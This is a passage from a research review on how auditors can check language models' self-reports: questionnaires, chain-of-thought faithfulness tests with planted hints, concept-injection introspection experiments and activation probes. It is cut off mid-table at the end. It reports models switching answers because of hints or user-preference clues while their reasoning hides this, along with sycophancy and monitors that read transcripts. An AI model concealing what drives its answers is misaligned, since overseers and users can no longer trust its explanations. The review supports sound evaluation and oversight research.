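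In his results, self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model panel's ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. An auditor who used the panel alone would have concluded that models describe this trait fairly well. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04, uncorrected for the study's other comparisons), but it is still a good reason to have people rate at least a sample of the replies.

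### When reports do predict behaviour

The most favourable evidence comes from asking about a specific intention. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on four tasks from *The Personality Illusion*. It compared Big Five items with items such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". Such items come from the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory that people's intentions and attitudes towards a particular act predict whether they do it. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

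The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire wording, and measured whether the combinations that raised a model's self-report also changed its behaviour. Contreras's comparison instead ranks models against each other. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, specific items correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. The best Big Five traits correlated with it at only 0.06 to 0.07.

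The table shows the effect of moving the task to a separate conversation. The last two columns give the correlation between a model's results in the two set-ups, first for the self-report and then for the behaviour.

| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Consistency of report | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
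| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the match disappeared when the questionnaire was removed. The models still gave fairly similar reports, but their sycophancy no longer varied in line with those reports. Each questionnaire described a policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game, and had worked as a mild instruction, because a model that had just read about a policy tended to follow it.

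If we treat the consistency figures as rough reliabilities, the reliability ceiling for sycophancy is about zero, so no report could have predicted which settings would make a model more sycophantic. The ceiling for honesty is about 0.60, so the observed correlation of 0.53 is close to the highest that could be expected.

In the implicit bias task, models paired names from different social groups with good or bad attributes. Oddly, they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias under the same settings in which they gave more stereotyped answers. That relationship was stable enough to be useful, but an auditor who took the reports at face value would expect less bias in the settings that produced more.

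Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive match between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations when the researchers pooled the tasks. The large Qwen model's match fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models 30 detailed characters to play made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but no model that had lost its match recovered it. The match for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38, and the match for sycophancy rose only to 0.09.

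A model's descriptions of itself therefore match its behaviour better when the questions are specific. Asking and testing in the same conversation also appears to improve the match, but partly because it changes the behaviour. An auditor who wants to know how a model will act for its users should ask about a particular act and test it in a separate conversation, as Kocielnik and colleagues recommend. Even then, a good match on one task is weak evidence of a match on another.

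### Planted hints

Models also give reasons for individual answers, and these explanations are self-reports too. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. To test this, an auditor can ask a question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the auditor then checks whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Because the auditor added the hint, they know what changed without relying on the model's account.

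In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer, and another claimed that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. Model size had little effect on this rate.

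Acknowledgement rates also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that offered a stolen answer key, 53.9% of those that cited a professor, and 35.5% of those that cited an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. This gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and a rate for the professor hint of 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Reasoning can easily mention the professor and still present the answer as the model's own conclusion.

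The wording of the hints also affects the rate. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while he reports that Chen and colleagues found 39% in 2025. His figure is probably higher in part because his hints were more explicit. Chen and colleagues found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that figure is a poor guide to current Claude models.

Some of the switches may not have been due to the hints, since Young ran each question only once without a hint. If a model changed 9% of its answers between two identical runs, about a third of those changes, or 3% of all questions, would land on the hinted option by chance. The model would then look unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. In Young's tests, models switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs on average, so chance switches could matter most for the models that hints moved least. Running each question several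 times without the hint would show how common they are.

A hint in a multiple-choice exam is also rather artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) instead gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences. In one scenario, the user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the clues reveal the user's politics. The clues were either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and they appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

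Gema and colleagues looked at answers that matched the user's preference and measured how often the model's reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this was less common when the clue to the preference came through a tool instead of the user's message, and less common when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between the user's message and the tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. AI agents get much of their information from tools, so an audit that puts every clue in the user's message would make their reasoning look more complete than it is.

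Telling the models to name the source of everything they used did not reliably fix the problem. The gap in how often models tailored answers without saying so narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about clues in the user's message.

### What a missing hint means

An explanation that leaves out a hint is not necessarily false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that written reasoning compresses a much larger computation and may be incomplete. When they let models generate more text, the models mentioned hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

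Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, but they disagree with Zaman and Srivastava less than the titles suggest. They want developers to keep using written reasoning for monitoring and object to treating it as an explanation without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all reasoning is faithful. If the reasoning omits a hint that mattered, that is a serious defect for an auditor relying on it to find such hints.

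*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. Copying an answer letter from a hint takes no reasoning, so hint tests probably show written reasoning at its least faithful.

### When the auditor cannot see the reasoning

Young, like Gema and colleagues, could read the full reasoning because the models were open-weight. Public interfaces to closed models often return only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. If a summary does not mention a hint, the auditor cannot tell whether the full reasoning did.

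The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning text. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt asked only for a choice of answer, so a single-letter reply would also count as failing to acknowledge the hint.

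Auditors can sometimes do almost as well without the model's reasoning. Gema and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna as a monitor to read transcripts and score how far each answer had been tailored to the user. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73 with the reasoning included. Removing the reasoning lowered this by at most 0.02, because most of what the monitor could detect was visible in the clues and the answer.

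Some tests require an interface that lets the auditor write part of the model's reasoning, not just read it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a thought into the reasoning, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer, and then checking whether the model discloses it.

An auditor with only final replies can instead test whether an explanation predicts what the model does next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Another model, the predictor, then guesses how the first would judge a similar patient who differs in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation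 delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%, because the error rate falls by a quarter. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Using the models' reasoning in place of their explanations led to the same conclusion.

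But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors wrong. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The models' own explanations were also more useful than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outsider reading the same text lacks.

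## Can text show that a model has access to its own internal states?

A model can describe itself correctly without privileged access to its own internal states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a physical measurement. A model that says "I tend to add disclaimers" may be right, but anyone who has read a few chatbot replies could say the same.

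Text can provide evidence of privileged access when a model predicts its own behaviour better than an equally informed outsider does. But the auditor checks such a prediction by running the model, so they could have learned how it behaves without asking for a prediction. To check a report of a hidden internal state, the auditor needs access to the model's activations.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

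The two-model comparison that works for task forecasts also works for behaviour in general. If both models have privileged access, each should predict its own behaviour better than the other model predicts it from the same information.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as what the second character of their answer to a given prompt would be. They then ran the prompt separately to check. The models could not write out any reasoning first. Before training, GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, little better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on equally many examples of the first model's behaviour. On new sets of prompts, accuracy was as follows:

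| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Llama predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o did, by 17 points, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

The models' self-predictions also changed when their behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, none of them to questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. Its predictions therefore relied on more than memorized facts about itself.

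Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of the answer it would give could work out that answer internally, such as "Fuji", and then report the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of their longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review, because a model cannot compute a whole review before producing its first token.

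The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared for sycophancy. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama. An auditor would care far more about sycophancy than about the second character of a response.

Binder and colleagues used commercial fine-tuning services, so an auditor could repeat the experiment without seeing any weights, but the results would apply to the fine-tuned model, which may differ from the one the public uses. An auditor using a plain API could instead put examples of A's behaviour in both models' prompts. The weak results before fine-tuning suggest that models of that generation would have shown little self-knowledge in this test, but newer models might do better.

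### Comparing a model with its near twin

GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two models differ in many ways. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) addressed this problem by accounting for how similar models are to each other. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random seed used to start their training.

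They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differed very little. The model's own probabilities give its implicit preference:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model can read its own preferences, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match its twin's.

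The models usually identified the grammatical sentence, and one model's answers matched another's probabilities more closely when the two models were similar. But when the answers and probabilities came from the same model, they matched no more closely than this similarity would explain. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. None of these models had been fine-tuned for introspection.

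Comparing a model with its twin is fair, but the test has to detect a small difference. Suppose a model does use its internal states to answer, and its answers correlate at 0.25 with its own probabilities, roughly the highest value in the grammar experiment. If those probabilities correlate at 0.95 with its twin's, the answers would still correlate at about 0.24 with the twin's probabilities. The study is good evidence against a large effect in these models, but weaker evidence against a small one.

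To repeat this test, an auditor would need the probabilities that a model assigns to whole sentences. These are not available for most commercial models, so the researchers used only open ones.

### Guessing one's own temperature

Another test needs only a plain API that lets the auditor set the temperature. Comsa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its sampling temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) repeated this test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models, but varied the instructions. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence.

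The researchers then gave other models the sentences and the prompts that had produced them. The model that wrote a sentence was no better at guessing the sampling temperature than a model that only read it, and neither beat chance.

Temperature is a slightly odd thing to ask about, though, because the software applies it after the model has computed its logits. When the first token is drawn, no activation records the setting. A model could still have an advantage over a reader, because it could notice that the software kept choosing words the model had given low probabilities. The models tested seem not to have done this, but their failure is weak evidence about whether models can access states that do exist in their activations.

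### Reporting preferences that nobody could guess

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to have random preferences that the models could then be asked to report. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth, who always chose between condos. For each chooser, they assigned random weights between −100 and +100 to five attributes, such as ceiling height. They trained the models on 50 of each chooser's choices without showing them the weights.

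In separate conversations, the trained models made new choices and reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. From the choices, the researchers estimated the weights the models were really using. The table gives the correlation of those weights with the reports:

| Reports from | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, before training on choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
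| The same model, also trained on correct reports for other choosers | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense. They also could not have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because those were in other conversations. This is strong evidence that the reports contain information about how the models choose.

The study by Plunkett and colleagues is weaker evidence of privileged access because it did not compare the models with an equally informed outsider. Anyone who sees enough of a model's choices can estimate the weights behind them, as the researchers did. They take no position on whether the models introspected.

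An auditor needs a fine-tuning service to plant random preferences in a model. With a plain API, the auditor could compare the model's existing preferences with its reports, but a model could report accurately without access to its internal states if it used common sense both to choose and to describe its choices.

A model's report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes, a concern that *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) attributes to Morris and Plunkett. Training a model on Macbeth's choices might create one mechanism for choosing condos and a separate one for describing Macbeth's tastes. If the first mechanism later changed, the description would stay the same and become false.

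In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3-32B, an open model, to look for a shared mechanism. Early in training, the model's choices matched the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included a report. An auditor can detect this difference in the reports' accuracy from text by comparing them with the model's choices.

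The researchers then trained 32 pairs of small add-ons to the early and late versions. Both members of each pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each add-on, the researchers scored how much each component mattered for choosing and for reporting. The average similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Switching on only the components that mattered most for one task also reproduced the other task more efficiently in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones.

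This is evidence that the choices and the reports have a common cause. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the method cannot yet certify an individual model. A model that reports accurately but has a low score might be right for unrelated reasons. Measuring the scores also requires access to the model's internals.

### Injecting a thought

Lindsey's experiment with text in capital letters avoids some of these problems, because the researcher creates the state that the model has to report. The method is called concept injection. The researcher adds a pattern $v_c$, the difference between the model's activations on text about a concept and on neutral text, at one layer:

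$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell} + \alpha\,v_c$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the prompt that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* prints in full, the researcher tells the model that half the trials will contain an injected thought. The model then has to say whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.

The prompt's wording is the same whether or not the researcher injects anything, so an outsider reading it could only guess whether an injection took place. For the same reason, a text-only auditor cannot run the test. If the model writes "I notice an injected thought about shouting", the auditor cannot check the claim without knowing what happened to the activations.

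The best evidence that models have access to their own internal states is that they rarely report an injected thought when there was none. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, notes that the production models Lindsey tested gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. But even a correct report may contain invented details. Lindsey warns that Claude Opus 4.1 may have been embellishing when it called the injected thought "overly intense", perhaps because of how the prompt described the experiment.

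A model might also detect an injection only because the injection is still disturbing its reply. To rule this out, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, and ended the injection before asking about it. The text of that first part was fixed, so the model could not learn about the injection from its own words. With an explanatory document in the prompt, the probability that the model answered "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one.

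### What the reports are detecting

The main objection is that a model may detect that something is odd without detecting that its activations have changed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this with a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", which left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the trials were all either normal or injected, but they also often reported an injection in the gaslight trials. This could be because the question offered only "injection" or "nothing", and a misleading prompt does push the model towards a concept. Singh and colleagues therefore added an option for prompt manipulation. Llama still performed near chance and tended to choose injection, while Qwen tended to say nothing had happened.

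These results undermine the claim that the models can tell that their activations have been altered. They do not show that the models lack access to their states because, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a system could know what state it is in without knowing what caused it. A text-only auditor can catch false reports of an injection by running the gaslight trials, which need only a prompt. Testing whether the model reports real injections requires someone who can alter its activations.

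Singh and colleagues make a stronger case against another kind of experiment. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Success was meant to show that the model could monitor its activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the word representations that enter the model's first layer. These classifiers matched or beat the model for one of the two ways of forming the groups. For the other, Singh and colleagues chose groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the larger group.

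The same researchers found this problem in a test of whether a model knows how strongly it holds a belief. For example, the model may have learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt says it is Rome. Llama 3 70B predicted its own category of belief strength with 46% and 54% accuracy on two versions of the task, while classifiers that saw only "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that other standard tests of whether models can put their internal states into words can also be solved without access to those states. Before crediting a model with self-knowledge, an auditor should check how well the test can be solved from the prompt alone.

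### Detecting an injection without knowing what it was

Detecting an injection and naming its content may be separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partly recognized the concepts, its wrong guesses should have been related to them.

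An injected pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write about bread, whether or not it has recognized anything, and this effect may explain its right answers. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting before the reply began, Qwen detected about as many injections as before but mentioned the right concept much less often at the middle and later layers. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones.

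Injections can also lead a model to make false claims. At one setting, an injection led Qwen to agree 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the detection is genuine, because at some layers the model reported its own injections clearly more often than it made any of these false claims. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, their true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

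Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more recognition of content. When their model was asked to pick the injected concept from a list of nine, it favoured the right one 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, using the best prompt and a readout from an intermediate layer. It never picked cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may have directly raised the probability of the right option. Their own results on wrong guesses are harder to explain if models usually recognize the content, but recognition could vary with the concept and the model.

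### When a model says it detected nothing

A denial is even weaker evidence than a positive report. Without the explanatory document, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model had a 0.2% probability of saying "yes" with no injection and 0.3% with one. Detecting that difference by sampling would take about 39,000 replies in each condition. Yet the researchers could see a clear signal in the model's middle layers that faded before the output.

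The prompt had large and somewhat erratic effects. The highest accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text. The explanatory document that helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A text-only auditor who got a denial would not know whether the model lacked access or the prompt had failed to elicit it.

Ferrara found that eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters could not tell whether their computation had been changed. When he asked them, their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The information was present in at least two of the models, because a probe could detect the changes with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy. After he trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report interventions, it correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

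The untrained Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, so the answer alone could not show whether a run had been altered. However, its confidence in that answer separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for injected "pain" states. These states changed a model's behaviour and remained readable where it formed its answer, and the model could learn through training to name them without error. Without that training, it reported them no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

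### Tracing a report back to its cause

Researchers can also follow an injection through the model to see whether it causes the report. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to name the position or answer "none". They read each answer from the logits for the first token, before the model had written anything. Average accuracy on injected trials was between 44% and 66%, compared with 10% for guessing a position at random. Injecting random patterns of the same size did not produce this result.

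The researchers then looked at attention heads, which draw in information from other positions. A group of 32 "gate" heads influenced whether the model reported an injection, and one or two later "router" heads influenced which position it named. Copying the gate heads' output from a run with an injection into a run without one made false reports more common.

Another experiment combined gate outputs from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at another. The models' answers matched the router's position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's position in only 3% to 5%. The text was the same throughout, so this is direct evidence that the internal change causes the report.

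The accuracy figures probably overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that worked best and tuned the layer and strength. Llama 3.1 8B also reported an injection in 37% of trials that had none. Still, the experiment shows that small models can sometimes report injections, so size alone cannot explain Ferrara's null result. The choice of intervention and the form of the question probably matter too.

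Injected patterns are artificial, so a mechanism that detects them might be unrelated to ordinary self-reports. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that the two are related. In models fine-tuned to report signals from their own computation, the components that detect anomalies also helped to report those signals. The study does not establish whether models have privileged access without fine-tuning.

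### Three definitions of introspection

Part of this dispute is about what counts as introspection. Comsa and Shanahan count an accurate report as introspection if the state it describes helped cause it. Song and colleagues also require privileged access, meaning that the model's process must be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Singh and colleagues further require that the model represent the state as its own.

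| Example | Caused by the state | Privileged access | Represents its own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing temperature from one's own sentence | yes, when accurate | no | no |
| Predicting one's own short answers | yes | yes, compared with another model | not shown |
| Reporting randomly assigned preferences | probably | not tested | not shown |
| Detecting an injection | yes | yes | disputed |

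The first definition is useful because researchers can test whether a model meets it by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. It also allows self-knowledge by inference. Some philosophers think people learn about their own minds partly by the same reasoning they use on others, so a stricter definition could exclude much of what people call introspection.

Song and colleagues give the example of a person whose temperature is taken while they sleep. The person wakes, reads the thermometer, and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. If a model's self-knowledge is like this, an auditor can ask another model about the first instead of trusting the first model's own report.

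Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access is too weak a requirement. A model uses its activations whenever it judges whether a film review is positive, but this does not count as introspection. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could detect many injections without representing anything about itself. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish such a rule from self-monitoring, so the third requirement needs evidence from inside the model.

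Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an unusual internal change is introspection if the model's report depends on the change, does not come from reading the model's own output, and does not simply translate the change into an answer. Their work on gate heads is a step towards showing that a model meets these conditions, but Singh and colleagues set a stricter requirement, and nobody has yet shown that a model meets it.

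For an auditor, privileged access is the most useful of the three standards, because it determines whether asking the model can reveal anything that asking an outsider would not. The third standard still matters when the auditor wants to rely on the model's reports in unfamiliar situations. A mechanism that responds to anything unusual may work well in a controlled experiment but give a false report when a user writes a strange prompt.

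## What do activations and weights show that text does not?

Activations can hold information about ordinary matters, such as whether the model's answer is right, as well as about injected thoughts. An auditor can use a probe to extract some of this information without asking the model anything. How much this helps depends on how much the replies or log-probabilities already reveal.

### How a probe works

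In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) used a probe to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem when it had barely started on it. The method has five steps:

1. Give the model 1,500 problems, half easy and half hard, and record its activations after the first few tokens of reasoning.
2. Let it finish, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the activations from 80% of the problems.
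4. Test the classifier on the other 20%.
5. Compare it with a classifier that has no access to the activations.

The classifier multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations. Fitting sets the coefficients $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ tends to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones. It doesn't change the model. For example, if there are two activations, 1.2 and 0.4, with coefficients 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the total is $2 \times 1.2 - 1 \times 0.4 - 0.5 = 1.5$ and the probability $p$ is about 82%.

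After four reasoning tokens, David's probe had an AUROC of 0.84. A classifier based on the length of the reasoning and the model's uncertainty about the next token reached at most 0.59.

That comparison makes the probe look better than it is, because Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones. Knowing only which half a problem came from would be enough for an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, so it found more than difficulty, but less than the headline figure suggests. David also cut replies off at 512 tokens, a length that more than a third of them reached, so some of the "wrong" answers were probably just unfinished.

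Results from an internal probe can be badly misleading without a comparison to the text. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write conclusions to logical arguments. For a 4-billion-parameter model under strict marking, ten surface features of the reply, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are visible in the text.

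### Information the model may not use

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations. The model may still make no use of it when it answers.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five model variants multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. A probe distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.985 for every model. It also worked on kinds of error absent from its training data. The replies gave no sign that anything was wrong, and four of the models never hedged in 258 replies each.

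But the same probe did no better than chance at predicting whether the planted error would spoil the final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). When the researchers had the model redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged 32% to 39% of the problems instead of 96% to 100%, but accuracy did not improve. Whatever the probe was detecting does not seem to have driven the final answers.

This is weaker evidence about failure in general. Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect planted errors, and a probe trained on failures might have predicted failure. The standard models also solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so there were few cases where a planted error could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

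### Facts and probabilities that do not reach the reply

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model holds internally but does not produce. They asked three small open models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom a person married. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it had not come up. They then measured knowledge by how well a score ranks the answers:

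$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so ranking five pairs correctly gives a $K$ of 0.83. The researchers computed $K$ from the probability of each answer, from the probability that the model would call it "True", and from a probe. The probe gave the highest $K$ for all three models. Its lead averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

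For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor relying on repeated sampling would have concluded that the model did not know the answer.

The probe had an advantage because it was trained on about 2,000 questions with known answers, while the other scores involved no training. Gekhman and colleagues also didn't test Sam and colleagues' follow-up questions, which matched or beat simple probes on some question sets.

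A model's stated confidence can also be less accurate than a probe's reading of its activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. Forecasts it stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% came true 44% of the time. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe. But the probe was no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.758 for stated confidence. An auditor who had the same forecasts and knew their outcomes could have got much of the improvement by recalibrating the stated figures, for example by changing 93% to 70%.

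Probes did discriminate better than stated confidence on two general-purpose models. For GLM-4.5-Air, the AUROC was 0.783 for the probe and 0.691 for stated confidence, and the probe kept a clear lead after the researchers dropped replies whose reasoning had already given a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's remaining lead after a similar check could be due to chance.

The same study removed news articles from the forecaster's prompt one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the forecast by more than 5 points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would between runs on the same prompt. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases. The researchers call this a lie detector, but the forecast is part of the reply, so an auditor who made the same comparison with text alone would also have seen it move.

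### A bad threshold, a missing verdict or nothing to find

Villuri and colleagues propose a way to distinguish between information that only a probe can recover and information that the model expresses badly. They took 600 valid logical arguments and made an invalid version of each with a single edit to its conclusion. The model had to reply YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it did not. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, replied YES all 1,200 times, so it was right half the time and its replies had an AUROC of 0.5.

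The logits contained far more. At temperature zero, with only these two replies allowed, the model writes YES whenever this margin is above zero:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 3.8, 3.4 and 3.0, and three invalid ones have margins of 3.2, 2.5 and 2.2. All six are above zero, so the model replies YES every time. Yet the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine valid-invalid pairs, which is an AUROC of 0.89. If the model replied YES only when the margin was at least 2.93, it would get five of the six right.

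Those margins are invented, but the real ones followed much the same pattern. Their AUROC was 0.887, all 1,200 were positive, and the best threshold was about 2.93. The researchers fitted the threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures in their data, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. This threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 90%.

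When a model's replies carry no information, comparing the margin with the probe separates three cases:

| Case | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What recovers the information |
|---|---|---|---|
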